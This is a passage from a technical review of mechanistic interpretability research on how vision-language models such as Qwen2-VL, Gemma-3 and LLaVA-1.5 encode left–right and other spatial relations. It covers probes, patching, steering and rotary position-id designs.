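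Chandhok and colleagues conclude from their probes' low scores on relations that the encoder had lost the arrangement. However, the probes received only the average of all the patch vectors or tokens, which can be the same for both arrangements even if the individual vectors differ, as in the earlier example of the cup and the plate. LLaVA-1.5's written answers were right 63% of the time in the 7B version and 74% in the 13B version, whereas its language model scored 25.6% without the picture. The tokens must therefore contain more information about the relation than the probe could extract from their average.

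### Position in the objects and the background

Cui, Prakash and colleagues kept the tokens separate. They studied Qwen2-VL-7B and 2B, Qwen3-VL-8B, Gemma-3-4b and Pixtral-12B. Most of their pictures show three coloured squares, shapes or everyday objects in a row or column. The model completes a sentence such as "The color of the square to the left of the green square is", where the named square is always the middle one. Pixtral scores 55% to 63%, and the other models are nearly perfect. The researchers also combined photographs from the What'sUp dataset into 1,074 three-object scenes.

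The researchers trained linear probes on the image tokens right after the connector to predict whether an object was on the left, in the middle or on the right. They used the tokens over the objects in 90 pictures for training, and the probes were almost perfect on 30 others. When the researchers applied the same probes to the background, the probes labelled the tokens above and below each square with that square's position, so the predictions formed strips from the top of the picture to the bottom. For a column of squares, the strips were horizontal.

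Cui, Prakash and colleagues take this to mean that the background encodes the order of the objects near it. But strips would also appear if every token encoded only its own column, since the tokens above the left-hand square share its columns. Their encoder results support this simpler explanation for Gemma, which adds a learned position vector to every patch. Before the first attention layer, when no information has moved between patches, the probe already gave the correct label a probability of 0.90 on the background inside the strip and 0.20 outside it. In Qwen2-VL-7B, which has only a rotary position code, the probe started at chance and the strips formed over the first five to ten layers.

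To separate a square's column from its rank in the row, the researchers drew the same three squares further left or further right, so that the rightmost square of one layout was in the same column as the leftmost square of the other. A probe that uses only the column can label the other squares correctly but is at chance on the shared column, so its overall accuracy is about 83%. In Gemma, a probe trained on both layouts scored 81% before the first layer and 99% at layer 10. In Qwen2-VL-7B, accuracy rose from 23% to 99.9%. By then, a square's vector contains some information about the squares around it.

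The column also still matters. A probe trained on one layout and tested on the other was right only 2% of the time in Gemma and 49% in Qwen2-VL-7B, again at layer 10. A probe that had learned only rank would have done equally well on both layouts.

*Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* seems to contradict these high scores, but it tested different models on a different task. Its probes had to identify the exact row and column of every token in ordinary photographs. They worked in the encoders' early layers and largely failed in the last ones, and after the connector only the four corners of the picture gave a strong signal. Picking one of LLaVA's 24 columns in any photograph is much harder than telling left, middle and right apart in a picture of three squares. Information about rough left-right position could well remain after information about the exact column has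 weakened.

### Exchanging strips and objects

Patching shows which of this information the models use. Cui, Prakash and colleagues used the test with red, blue and black squares described earlier, starting with the last token of the prompt and working backwards. In Qwen2-VL-7B, patching the last token's state at layers up to 19 left the answer at the original red. At layers 20 to 22 the answer became blue, the colour at the copied place in the row, and from layer 23 on it became black, the answer from the other run. The last token therefore receives the target's place in the row first and its colour afterwards. All five models showed the same sequence, for example at layers 18 to 21 of 28 in Qwen2-VL-2B and 22 to 25 of 36 in Qwen3-VL-8B.

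To find where the order comes from, the researchers swapped image tokens between pictures to change the position information inside the vectors but not the colours. Suppose the original picture shows red, green and blue squares from left to right, and a second picture shows blue, green and red. The researchers replaced the tokens of the red square on the left of the original with those of the red square on the right of the second picture, and did the reverse for blue. Each place in the sequence kept the same colour and language-model position ids, but the red square's vectors now came from the right side of a picture. When asked what is left of green, the model should still answer red if it relies on token order or numbering, but blue if it relies on the position information inside the vectors.

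Qwen2-VL-7B didn't reliably change its answer when the researchers exchanged only the tokens over the squares. When they exchanged the background strips as well, the model's answer switched to blue. This larger exchange worked on the connector's output and on the language model's states up to about layer 24, by which point the last token has already received the information used for the answer. It also worked with photographic backgrounds.

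A square covers 4 of the picture's 144 tokens and a strip covers 48, so exchanging both strips replaces two-thirds of the picture. A model that was merely disrupted by this large change would be unlikely to switch to the predicted colour so consistently, so the experiment is strong evidence that the vectors' position information determines the answer. It is weaker evidence that the background is special, because after the small exchange the many unchanged tokens around each square still indicate its old column and may outweigh the few that indicate the new one.

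The result has three exceptions. In Qwen3-VL-8B, exchanging strips had no effect in the connector's output but did have an effect from layer 1 of the language model onward. This model also feeds features from intermediate encoder layers into the first layers of the language model, so the ordinary image tokens aren't the only route for visual information. In Gemma, when the objects were in a column, exchanging the encoder's output didn't change the answer. In Pixtral, exchanging strips had an effect only at layers 8 to 17, and the effect was weak for most vertical arrangements.

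Cui, Prakash and colleagues conclude that Pixtral's language model works out the order itself, and suggest that this may explain its poor scores on the synthetic pictures. But Pixtral answered 90% of their COCO-spatial questions correctly, compared with 60% for Qwen2-VL-2B and 53% for Gemma. Either the lack of an order signal from Pixtral's encoder matters little in photographs, or the encoder does supply one for them.

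### The order that the language model adds

If the encoder's position information is missing, the language model can partly compensate. To test this, the researchers replaced each square's tokens with those of a square of the same colour shown alone in the middle of a picture, and took all background tokens from an empty picture. Every square's vectors now indicated the same place, so only the order and numbering of the tokens still distinguished left from right. The table gives accuracy in per cent before and after this change.

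| Model | Squares | Shapes | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 100 → 60 | 100 → 62 | 100 → 43 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 100 → 62 | 100 → 51 | 96 → 19 |
| Gemma-3-4b | 98 → 57 | 99 → 64 | 99 → 54 |
| Pixtral-12B | 55 → 41 | 55 → 78 | 63 → 42 |

The paper compares these scores with a chance level of 33%, which all but one exceed. But the question names the middle object, so a model that can identify the three objects but not their order can rule that one out and guess correctly half the time. Most of the remaining scores are only slightly above 50%, and some are below it. The accuracy figures alone are therefore weak evidence for a second source of order.

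Patching gives better evidence. Exchanging only the tokens over the squares had no reliable effect before, but in the altered pictures it reversed Qwen2-VL-7B's answer at layers 11 to 20 of the language model. The vectors that entered the language model contained no order, so these layers must have created it. Qwen3-VL-8B behaved the same way at layers 12 to 23. The test uses only picture pairs that the altered model answers correctly, which left very few pairs in some conditions, but lucky guesses among them wouldn't produce a consistent reversal.

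This order also differs in kind from the encoder's. With the two shifted layouts, exchanging the encoder's strips gave substantial probability to both the answer based on rank and the answer based on column. When only the language model's order was available, nearly all the probability went to the answer based on rank.

The language model also seems to recover exact positions. In *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models*, the probes for a token's row and column did poorly at the start of the language model and best at about layer 12 in LLaVA-7B, layer 13 in LLaVA-13B and layer 7 in InternVL3.5-8B. The paper suggests that the corners show the language model where rows end. With the row width W, measured in tokens, it could convert a token's place i in the sequence into a row r and a column c using i = rW + c. For example, if W = 24 and counting starts from zero, token 100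 is in row 4 and column 4. A model whose grid always has the same width could also learn W in training, without using the corners.

Other results also indicate that the language model can make up for a weaker encoder. In *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025) blocked self-attention in three models built on CLIP, so that less information moved between patches. The language model largely recovered the lost performance. In the position-code experiments of Cui, Yang and colleagues, however, left–right accuracy fell to about 50% once the column code was gone. The language model can rebuild some information in a scene of three squares, but that may not be enough for ordinary photographs.

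### Amplifying the ordering directions

Cui, Prakash and colleagues then tried to repair errors on COCO-spatial. They trained probes on objects from questions the model had answered correctly, then steered the model by adding the probes' directions w to every image token, with a strength α between 1 and 15. Because they changed every image token, they didn't need to know where the objects were. They asked each question with the answer options in both orders and counted it as correct only if the model was right both times, so random guessing would score 25%. As a control, they added random directions.

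| Change to the model or prompt | Gemma-3-4b (%) | Qwen2-VL-2B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53 | 60 |
| Ordering directions, best strength for each question | 72 | 82 |
| Random directions, best strength for each question | 57 | 65 |
| Ordering directions, one strength for all questions | 65 | 77 |
| Random directions, one strength for all questions | 56 | 65 |
| Ordering directions, α = 6, all questions asked again | 54 | 71 |
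| No added direction, step-by-step reasoning | 46 | 75 |

The gains to 72% and 82% are upper bounds, because picking the best strength for each question requires knowing the right answer. The figures for a single strength are fairer, but the researchers still chose that strength on the same errors they were trying to correct. To check this, they chose the strength on about 70% of the errors and tested it on the rest. In Qwen2-VL-2B, the ordering directions corrected 18 of the 52 remaining errors and random directions corrected 9. In Gemma, the ordering directions corrected 15 of 62 and random directions 7. For Gemma's left–right errors alone, the ordering directions corrected 9 of 41 and random directions 7, which is no clear difference. The difference was much clearer on scenes made from What'sUp photographs. There, the ordering directions corrected 15 of 33 errors in Qwen2-VL-2B, where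 random directions corrected none, and 78 of 134 in Gemma, where random directions corrected 17.

All of these figures, except those in the last two rows of the table, rest on the assumption that correct answers stay correct. That assumption matters a great deal for questions with two options, where anything that reverses a wrong answer makes it right. When the researchers asked every question again at α = 6, Qwen2-VL-2B lost 6% of its correct answers and corrected 37% of its errors, so its accuracy improved. Gemma lost 19% and corrected 23%, and its accuracy hardly changed. Asking Qwen2-VL-2B to reason step by step raised its accuracy more than the amplification did, although it also turned more correct answers into wrong ones. Step-by-step reasoning lowered Gemma's accuracy.

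It also isn't obvious why the method works. According to the paper's formula, every token receives the same addition αw, so the difference between the cup's vector and the plate's stays as it was:

(h_cup + αw) − (h_plate + αw) = h_cup − h_plate.

Such a shift carries no information about which object is on the left. Where it improves accuracy, as in Qwen2-VL-2B, the correct information must already have been in the tokens, and the shift must have changed how later layers used it. The effect may not be very specific to one axis. Directions from a left–right probe corrected 33% of Qwen2-VL-2B's above–below errors, almost as many as directions from an above–below probe (35%). Cui, Prakash and colleagues see this as a sign of a shared code for "first" and "second". On seven benchmarks without spatial questions, the amplification lowered scores by at most 5 points at α = 6.

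### Information that arrives but isn't used

Several studies find that the encoder's output supports better answers than the full model gives. *Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) compared open models with direct readouts of their own encoders on tasks such as judging depth and finding matching points in two images. The full models did far worse, often close to chance, even though the visual information remained readable throughout the language model. Training up to ten extra prompt vectors helped only a little. According to the paper's project page, fine-tuning the language model improved results more than fine-tuning the encoder or the connector.

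A language model has far more parameters to adjust than a connector, so that comparison alone wouldn't prove much. Together with the readable states, it is good evidence that the main problem on these tasks arises after the connector. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) also found that the information in the image tokens didn't decline when they entered the language model. On tasks that involve outlining objects, it grew over the first two-thirds of the model and then dropped steeply.

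Dense pictures contain more detail that the connector could lose. In *Grid2Matrix* (2026), InternVL3.5-8B and Qwen3-VL-8B had to transcribe a grid cell by cell, and their accuracy collapsed as the grid grew. A probe on the encoder's output stayed accurate for much larger grids. But it read the vectors before the connector merged them, so the details could have been lost in the merging or in the language model. *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025) found a similar gap in three models. Linear probes recovered the coordinates of data points with 100% accuracy from the encoder but less accurately from the language model, although the lower accuracy doesn't prove that the coordinates were lost.

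A cup and a plate that each cover several tokens are an easier case than a dense grid. The strip exchanges show that the connectors of both Qwen2-VL models and Gemma pass on their left–right order in a form the language model uses. For details about as small as a single token, nobody has yet separated the effect of merging from what the language model does afterwards.

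## How the language model numbers the positions of image tokens

The language model gives each image token one or more position ids for its own rotary code. Text needs only one running number per token, but a picture has rows and columns, so the designers of a vision-language model have to decide how the ids should reflect them. Several research groups have blamed spatial errors on how these ids are assigned and have redesigned the scheme. But Cui, Yang and colleagues found that mirroring the ids barely changes left–right answers, which raises the question of what the ids do at all.

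### Numbering row by row

Qwen2.5-VL turns a square photograph 336 pixels wide into 12 by 12 image tokens. The simplest way to number them is to flatten the grid, which means reading it row by row like a page of text. Counting from zero, the token in row r and column c gets the id

i = 12r + c.

Rotary attention depends on the offset between two ids. With this numbering, the offsets match distances in the picture poorly.

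| Where the second token lies | Offset from the first |
|---|---|
| One column to the right | 1 |
| One row down | 12 |
| One row down, at the opposite edge (from column 11 to column 0) | 1 |
| Five columns to the right | 5 |
| One row down and seven columns to the left | 5 |

Horizontal neighbours are 1 position apart and vertical neighbours are 12 apart, which *C^2ROPE* (2026) describes as a loss of locality along the columns. LLaVA-1.5 has 24 tokens in a row, so its vertical neighbours are 24 apart. The last two lines of the table matter more for direction. In the 12-column grid, a cup five columns to the right of a plate has an offset of 5, and so does a cup seven columns to its left and one row down. An attention head therefore can't use the offset alone to determine which side the cup is on.

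The language model can compensate for this if it learns how long a row is, or if the vectors themselves carry position information from the encoder. Alam and colleagues still argue that flattening and CLIP-style encoders are among the main causes of spatial errors. When they retrained LLaVA under controlled conditions to test this, a two-dimensional rotary code raised scores on some benchmarks and lowered them on others. These mixed results don't fit well with the claim that flattening is a main cause.

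### Separate ids for rows and columns

M-RoPE, which Qwen2-VL introduced, gives each token three ids, p = (t, h, w), for time, height and width. It splits every query or key x into three parts and rotates each part by its own id. In the notation of Chen and colleagues,

M-RoPE(x, p) = concat(R_t x^(t), R_h x^(h), R_w x^(w)).

All tokens of one image share the same temporal id t, while the height id h and the width id w follow each token's row and column. A text token's three ids are equal, so text keeps the ordinary one-dimensional position code that the language model learned before it received images.

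Suppose ten text tokens with the ids 0 to 9 come before the 12-by-12 image. The image token in row r and column c gets (10, 10 + r, 10 + c), so the last one gets (10, 21, 21). The next text token takes the largest id so far plus one, which is 22, on all three axes. With row-by-row numbering, its id would have been 154. The two cups that had the same offset of 5 under row-by-row numbering now have different offsets, (0, 0, 5) and (0, 1, −7).

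The ids also matter when a program discards image tokens to save computation. *Where and How to Prune* (2026), a study of agents that operate computer interfaces from screenshots, shows by derivation that attention under M-RoPE depends on the separate offsets in time, height and width. If the remaining tokens keep their ids, two icons six columns apart stay six columns apart even if the tokens between them are discarded. Renumbering the remaining tokens would change that distance.

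### How little Qwen2.5-VL's column ids rotate

Having a separate id for the column doesn't guarantee that the id has much effect, because that also depends on how fast the pairs assigned to it turn. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Multimodal Positional Encoding in Vision–Language Models*, give the speed of pair i as

θ_i = b^(−2i/d),

where d is the length of a query and b is a constant called the base. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, d is 128 and b is one million. That makes 64 pairs, numbered 0 to 63, and each turns more slowly than the one before. The model gives them out in blocks: the first 16 to time, the next 24 to height and the last 24 to width. The fastest width pair is therefore pair 40, and it turns by

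1,000,000^(−80/128) = 10^(−3.75) ≈ 1.78 × 10⁻⁴ radians per column.

In a photograph 36 image tokens wide, the first and last columns are 35 steps apart, so even this pair of dimensions rotates by only 0.0062 radians, about a third of a degree, from one edge to the other.

| Axis | Pairs | Fastest pair (radians per step) | Slowest pair (radians per step) | Fastest pair over 35 steps (radians) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
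| Time | 0–15 | 1 | 0.039 | 35 |
| Height | 16–39 | 0.032 | 0.00022 | 1.1 |
| Width | 40–63 | 0.00018 | 0.0000012 | 0.0062 |

The column ids probably have only a small effect on attention. Rotating one pair by a small angle δ changes its contribution to the score by at most δ times the product of the lengths of its query and key parts. For the column ids to give one edge of the picture twice the attention weight of the other, the two scores would have to differ by ln 2, or about 0.69. Scores are divided by √128, so the products of the lengths would have to add up to at least about 1,260 over the 24 width pairs. Training could produce vectors that long in some heads, so the calculation doesn't rule out a larger effect.

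The fastest height pair rotates 178 times faster than the fastest width pair, so row ids can influence attention far more than column ids. This asymmetry comes from assigning the pairs in the order time, height, width, not from any property of images. Huang and colleagues warn that it could keep a model from learning consistent spatial relationships.

These tiny angles make it hard to explain why Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy fell when Zhang and colleagues shuffled the width ids. Even for width ids 100 apart, the rotations differ by only 0.018 radians in the fastest width pair. Either some heads have very long vectors in these pairs, or the shuffling disrupted something else.

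### Whether large image vectors drown out position

LLaVA-1.5's position ids rotate its vectors much more, because the model flattens the image into one sequence and rotates every pair of dimensions, including the fast-rotating ones, according to a single running number. *Beyond Semantics* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that position still has little influence in this model because the image tokens' vectors are too long.

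They measured vector lengths for 5,000 COCO photographs and captions, after the connector and before the language model. Text tokens had lengths of about 0.3 to 1, and image tokens about 10 to 1,000. The attention score of a query q and a key k is

|q| |k| cos φ / √d,

where φ is the angle between the two vectors after rotation. According to Qi and colleagues, long image vectors produce large scores, which would swamp the text. During training the model therefore learns to turn these scores down. Image tokens end up with little attention, and their positions have little effect on the answer.

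The finding about vector lengths is clear, but it doesn't fully support the argument based on it. Making a key ten times longer turns scores of 2 and 3 at two positions into 20 and 30, so the difference due to position grows along with everything else. The language model in LLaVA-1.5 also rescales each token's vector to a standard size before it computes queries and keys, so in the first layer, an image token of length 100 gives the same key as a token of length 1 that points in the same direction.

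A vector's length could still matter because each layer adds its output to the unscaled vector. Adding a perpendicular vector of length 1 turns a vector of length 1 by 45°, but one of length 100 by only about 0.6°. It would then be hard for the early layers to add new information to an image token, including its place in the sequence. This is a plausible reason why large vectors could hide position, but Qi and colleagues' derivation uses a different one.

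Their main behavioural evidence comes from randomly shuffling LLaVA-1.5-7B's image tokens just before they enter the language model. In a separate experiment, they rescaled the image vectors to the typical length of text vectors and repeated LLaVA's full training. A third version also used features from the encoder's middle layers. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Benchmark | Original | Tokens shuffled | Rescaled, retrained | Rescaled with middle layers, retrained |
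|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 | 78.2 | 77.4 | 78.8 | 79.2 |
| POPE | 87.3 | 87.1 | 87.3 | 87.7 |
| GQA | 61.4 | 58.6 | 62.0 | 62.5 |
| CV-Bench, relations and counting | 56.6 | 56.3 | 59.9 | 58.7 |

Shuffling the image tokens barely lowered accuracy, and Qi and colleagues conclude that the model treats the picture largely as a "bag of tokens". But shuffling removes only the position information in the tokens' order and ids. LLaVA's encoder also adds a learned position vector to every patch, so a token from the left edge may still encode its original location. If the model uses that information, shuffling would have little effect even though location matters. The choice of benchmarks could also hide an effect. POPE only tests whether an object is present, which rarely depends on position, and LLaVA-1.5 does so poorly on CV-Bench that its accuracy could not fall much. The largest drop was on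 GQA, whose questions combine several objects and attributes.

A compression experiment suggests that the benchmarks are part of the explanation. Qi and colleagues averaged neighbouring image tokens and retrained the model with 256, 64, 16 and then one token per image. Accuracy on GQA, POPE and CV-Bench never fell by more than 8.5%. They acknowledge that these benchmarks may not measure detailed spatial reasoning, since a model can do nearly as well on them with one image token.

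They therefore built their own test from 500 pictures, each with two to six coloured shapes. Half of the 3,000 questions are about a place in the image ("What color is at the bottom of the image?") and half are about the relation between two objects. The scores below are averages over questions that identify the objects by colour, by shape or by both.

| Questions | Original (%) | Rescaled (%) | Rescaled with middle layers (%) |
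|---|---|---|---|
| Place in the image | 76.3 | 79.6 | 83.4 |
| Relation between two objects | 36.9 | 39.0 | 46.2 |
| All | 56.6 | 59.3 | 64.8 |

Rescaling alone raised accuracy on the relation questions by 2.1 points, or 31 answers out of 1,500, which could be chance. For objects identified by shape, relation accuracy fell by 1.6 points. The largest gain, 8.4 points, was on questions about the colour at a given place. Rescaling may help the model somewhat, but these scores are weak evidence that it restores the model's use of position ids. The evidence would be better if shuffling lowered the rescaled model's accuracy more than the original's.

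Adding the encoder's middle layers helped with relations much more clearly. Qi and colleagues attribute this gain to spatial detail in the encoder's features rather than to the language model's position code. This explanation fits the evidence from other models that information about direction reaches the answer mainly through the encoder's vectors.

### Redesigned ids and rotation speeds

Huang and colleagues compared seven ways of numbering image tokens under the same conditions. They combined the encoder and connector of Qwen2.5-VL with the Qwen2.5-7B language model and trained each version on the same set of about two million examples. The encoder stayed frozen, so all seven versions received the same position information from it.

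Their two proposals change how pairs are assigned to axes. The interleaved version assigns the 64 pairs to time, height and width in turn, so each axis gets both fast and slow pairs. If width takes every third pair starting with pair 2, its fastest pair turns by 0.65 radians per column, over 3,600 times as fast as the fastest width pair in Qwen2.5-VL. The multi-head version assigns whole attention heads to a single axis, so that axis can use all the speeds in those heads.

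Both versions also restart the row and column ids from zero for every image. In the example above, the token in row 3 and column 5 would get (10, 3, 5) instead of (10, 13, 15). The rationale is that language models give special attention to small position ids.

The other designs come from earlier work. VideoRoPE and HoPE assign the slowest-rotating pairs of dimensions to time and centre the image's row and column ids on the line of text ids. *Circle-RoPE* (2025) places the image ids on a ring around that line, so that all image tokens are equally far from any given text token. The table gives average scores over 11 image benchmarks, six video benchmarks and eight test sets in which the model must draw a box around a described object.

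| Position code | Images | Video | Boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row by row | 62.2 | 51.6 | 73.5 |
| M-RoPE | 61.9 | 51.5 | 73.7 |
| VideoRoPE | 57.0 | 52.2 | 72.6 |
| HoPE | 57.1 | 53.0 | 73.3 |
| Circle-RoPE | 60.2 | 51.1 | 75.0 |
| Multi-head | 62.9 | 52.6 | 74.9 |
| Interleaved | 63.8 | 52.4 | 75.9 |

On average, row-by-row numbering did about as well as M-RoPE, even at drawing boxes. One would expect this if M-RoPE's column ids hardly rotate anything and the encoder supplies most of the location information. The differences were larger on some tasks. M-RoPE scored 7 points higher on questions about charts and 6 points lower on questions about infographics.

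The interleaved code scored 2.4 points higher on boxes than row-by-row numbering. Of this gain, 0.9 points came from the two-dimensional ids with interleaved speeds and 1.5 from restarting the ids. The gain was larger when Huang and colleagues repeated the comparison with Qwen3-VL-8B, where box accuracy rose from 70.1 to 75.5.

None of this directly tests left and right. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* gives long videos, rather than direction, as the reason the released model switched to interleaving. The older code did worse on long videos because it used only the fast pairs for time.

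VideoRoPE scored 60% on questions about scanned documents, compared with 81% for M-RoPE. VideoRoPE centres the image's ids, so those of a large image can overlap with the ids of the text the model is writing. The model sometimes repeated itself endlessly, for example by writing a string of ones, even when the researchers switched to the centred ids only after training. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model treats its own output as image tokens. When they instead put a larger gap between the image's ids and the text's, the model wrote fluent text that had little to do with the document.

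Speeding up the slow pairs didn't work in the language model either. Huang and colleagues tried a base of 10,000 instead of a million for the row and column axes, because row and column ids cover a much smaller range than text ids. The image average fell from 66.7 to 60.2, on the scale of their breakdown. They attribute the drop to a mismatch with the code that the language model had learned from text.

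Chen and colleagues propose a code that keeps the distance between text and image position ids fixed, instead of letting it depend on how much text lies between them.

### Faster rotations in the encoder

A similar change does seem to help a little in the image encoder. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reading Images Like Texts*, worked out how a rotary encoder represents the side on which an object lies. They reduced the picture to two patches, A and B, that lie m columns apart, and looked at how much A takes from B in one attention step. For a single pair with the speed θ, query (q₀, q₁) and key (k₀, k₁), the amount contains the term

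± (q₀k₁ − q₁k₀) sin(mθ),

with opposite signs for "left" and "right". The information about direction is therefore one quantity that switches sign. "In front" and "behind" depend on the row pairs instead, so they vary in different dimensions.

Measurements in Qwen2.5-VL-7B agreed with this. Li, Zhao and colleagues subtracted one object's average vector from the other's in photographs from the tabletop half of What'sUp. The differences for "left" and "right" pointed in opposite directions, and those for "in front" and "behind" lay along another axis. Removing the encoder's rotary code disrupted this pattern. Mixing vectors from "right" photographs into the objects of a "left" photograph lowered accuracy, while mixing in vectors from "behind" photographs barely lowered it.

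The sine in the formula also suggests a weakness. The slowest pairs in the encoder turn by about 0.0001 radians per column, so moving an object from 50 columns left of another to 50 columns right changes the sine by only about 0.01. Li, Zhao and colleagues therefore multiply each speed by

g(i) = 1 + α(2i/d)^p,

where α sets the strength and p determines how strongly the change concentrates on slow pairs. With α = 1 and p = 2, for instance, the fastest pair would keep its speed, a pair in the middle would turn 1.25 times as fast, and the slowest nearly twice as fast.

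Without retraining, this scaling raised Qwen2-VL-2B's accuracy from 53.2% to 58.3% on the tabletop photographs and from 74.6% to 77.3% on the table-and-chair photographs. On VSR and four sets of everyday photographs, the gains were between 0.1 and 1.6 points. Qwen2-VL-7B, which was already much better, gained between 0.3 and 1.6 points on all seven tests. After both models were fine-tuned on 60,000 examples, scaling added at most 2 points, and on one test the 7B model lost almost 1.

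The gains are consistent but mostly small. The explanation is also incomplete, because the fast pairs already give large sine values and could encode direction without the slow ones. The slowest pairs motivated the method, but a pair with a speed of 0.0001 is still very slow after doubling. Pairs in the middle of the range may account for more of the improvement than the slowest ones.

### Taking the ids away

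*Disentangling Multimodal Rotary Positional Embedding in Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates two possible uses of the ids. They indicate how far apart two parts of the picture are, and they also make some parts of the picture nearer to a word than others. In the 12-by-12 example, the first text token after the image has the width id 22, so it is one step from the rightmost column and twelve steps from the leftmost. A model could conceivably use this difference to tell the two sides apart.

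No single set of ids can remove one of these effects and keep the other. If a and b are two image tokens and x is a text token, then

R(p_b − p_a) = R(p_a − p_x)ᵀ R(p_b − p_x).

If the word x has the same rotation to both image tokens, the right-hand side is a rotation followed by its own reversal. The two image tokens then have no rotation relative to each other, so their positions no longer encode the picture's layout. Circle-RoPE's ring is not an exception, because image tokens at equal distances from a word can still have different rotations relative to it. For example, offsets of (3, 4) and (4, 3) rows and columns both have length 5, but they turn the row and column pairs by different amounts.

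Liu and colleagues therefore gave each image token two sets of position ids, one for attention between text and image and one for attention between image tokens. They could replace the real ids in either set with neutral ones, which are the same for every token in the image. They first did this in the released Qwen3-VL models, without retraining. "Spatial" below is the average of four spatial benchmarks, and "boxes" is the share of the model's boxes that overlap sufficiently with the correct one.

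| Model and test | Original ids (%) | Neutral between text and image (%) | Neutral between image tokens (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B, spatial | 43.6 | 43.9 | 42.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B, boxes | 82.4 | 82.5 | 18.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, spatial | 49.4 | 49.7 | 47.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, boxes | 87.1 | 87.0 | 16.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, spatial | 49.7 | 50.1 | 48.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, boxes | 86.1 | 86.1 | 5.3 |

Neutral position ids between text and image changed almost nothing, so these models don't use a word's distance from the left or right edge to any measurable extent. The Qwen3-VL result is much stronger evidence than a null result in Qwen2.5-VL, because Qwen3-VL's interleaved position encoding gives column positions fast rotations.

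Neutral ids between image tokens ruined the boxes but lowered the spatial scores by only 1.1 to 2.4 points. Scores on general visual benchmarks fell more, by 4 to 7 points. Part of the reason may be that the models started below 50% on the spatial benchmarks, so those scores had less room to fall. Still, if the models got most of their spatial knowledge from the ids, their spatial scores should have fallen more than their general ones.

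The collapse of the boxes shows that the released models rely on the ids for exact positions, or at least fail when all image tokens seem to be in one place. But a model can learn to place boxes without informative ids. Liu and colleagues also trained 2B and 4B models with neutral ids from the start, using Qwen3-VL's encoder, a new connector and a language model not yet trained on images. Box accuracy was 82.2% instead of 82.5% for the 2B model and 85.9% instead of 86.4% for the 4B model. The 4B model did clearly worse only under a much stricter standard of overlap, scoring 23.9% instead of 28.0%. Most of what a model needs to place a box can therefore come from the encoder's vectors, and the ids add precision.

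Training with neutral ids between text and image raised the spatial average by 1.2 points in the 2B model and 1.3 in the 4B model, averaged over three training runs. A word's distance from different parts of the image seems to be a small distraction that the model otherwise has to learn to ignore. *From Bias to Balance* (2025) also traces an unwanted effect to the language model's position code. Models gave inconsistent answers when the same visual detail appeared in different parts of an image, although the encoder recognised it everywhere. In that case the ids affect how well the model uses a detail, which is different from indicating where the detail is.

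### Do the ids tell left from right?

The results come from different models, tasks and edits, so they conflict less than they seem to. Of the null results from mirroring, only those from InternVL3-2B and Qwen3-VL-4B are informative, because these models' column ids rotate the vectors noticeably. In at least these two models, the ids contribute little to spatial direction as long as the encoder's position code is intact.

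The tasks in which position ids clearly matter require precise locations. A bounding box needs its edges in the right place, and a question about a document may depend on which number is in which row. Telling left from right requires only a rough location, which the encoder's vectors already supply.

Mirroring also keeps neighbouring tokens next to each other and gives every token an id that was used in training. Neutral ids put all tokens in the same position, which never happened when the released models were trained. Results from the retrained models, which had time to adapt, suggest that much of the damage to the boxes comes from this unfamiliarity.

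Consistent with the null results, Qi and colleagues report that the order of the image tokens has little influence in LLaVA-1.5. They see this as a cause of spatial errors, but Qwen3-VL-4B rarely confuses left and right on CV-Bench even though its answers hardly depend on the width ids. If the weak influence of token order contributes to LLaVA-1.5's errors, it is probably because that model gets less usable position information from its CLIP encoder, which LLaVA-1.5's training never updates.

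## How a relation is attached to the objects named in the question

The encoder's vectors indicate where objects are in a photograph, but the question refers to them with words such as "cup" and "plate". The model has to find both objects among the image tokens, connect each location with the right word, and keep track of which object the question is about. Because the question comes after the image, attention can carry the cup's location into the vector at the word "cup". Several studies have looked for it there.

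### Swapping states with a mirrored photograph

Kang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models*, ran models on photographs from COCO-spatial and on mirrored copies, with the same question both times. At one layer, they patched some states from the mirrored run into the original one. They measured

belief shift = (P_original − P_patched) / (P_original − P_mirrored),

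where each P measures how likely the model is to give the answer that is correct for the original photograph. A value of 0 means that the swap changed nothing. A value of 1 means that the model responded as if it had seen the mirrored photograph.

Swapping all the image tokens had a strong effect in early layers that faded with depth, while swapping all the text tokens had little effect at first but more in later layers. Swapping just the object words changed the answer only in a narrow band of middle layers. Information about location therefore seems to reach the words "cup" and "plate" about halfway through the network and move to later tokens soon after.

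As a control, Kang and colleagues repeated the experiment with recoloured photographs instead of mirrored ones. The belief shifts ranged erratically from about −20 to 20, which they took as a sign that mirroring isolates spatial information. But recolouring a photograph hardly changes a left–right answer, so the denominator of the formula is close to zero and the ratio can take almost any value. A more useful control, swapping the states of the same number of randomly chosen other words, had a much smaller effect than swapping the object words and their immediate neighbours.

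### Spatial IDs

If the vector at "cup" is roughly the word's meaning plus the cup's location, averaging can separate the two. Kang and colleagues placed pairs of rendered objects on natural backgrounds, in every combination of cells in a four-by-four grid, which gave 86,400 images. Let φ_o(i, j) be the state at the word for object o when the object is in cell (i, j). The spatial ID for that object is

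Δ_o(i, j) = φ_o(i, j) − (1/16) Σ φ_o(i′, j′),

where the sum runs over all 16 cells. Averaging over N objects gives a universal spatial ID:

Δ(i, j) = (1/N) Σ_o Δ_o(i, j).

Suppose the state at the word "cup" is (5, −1) when the cup is on the left and (5, 1) when it is on the right. Subtracting the mean, (5, 0), leaves (0, −1) and (0, 1). If the states at "plate" are (2, −1.2) and (2, 0.8), subtracting their mean, (2, −0.2), leaves the same two vectors. In this example, the first number identifies the object, and the second changes with its location.

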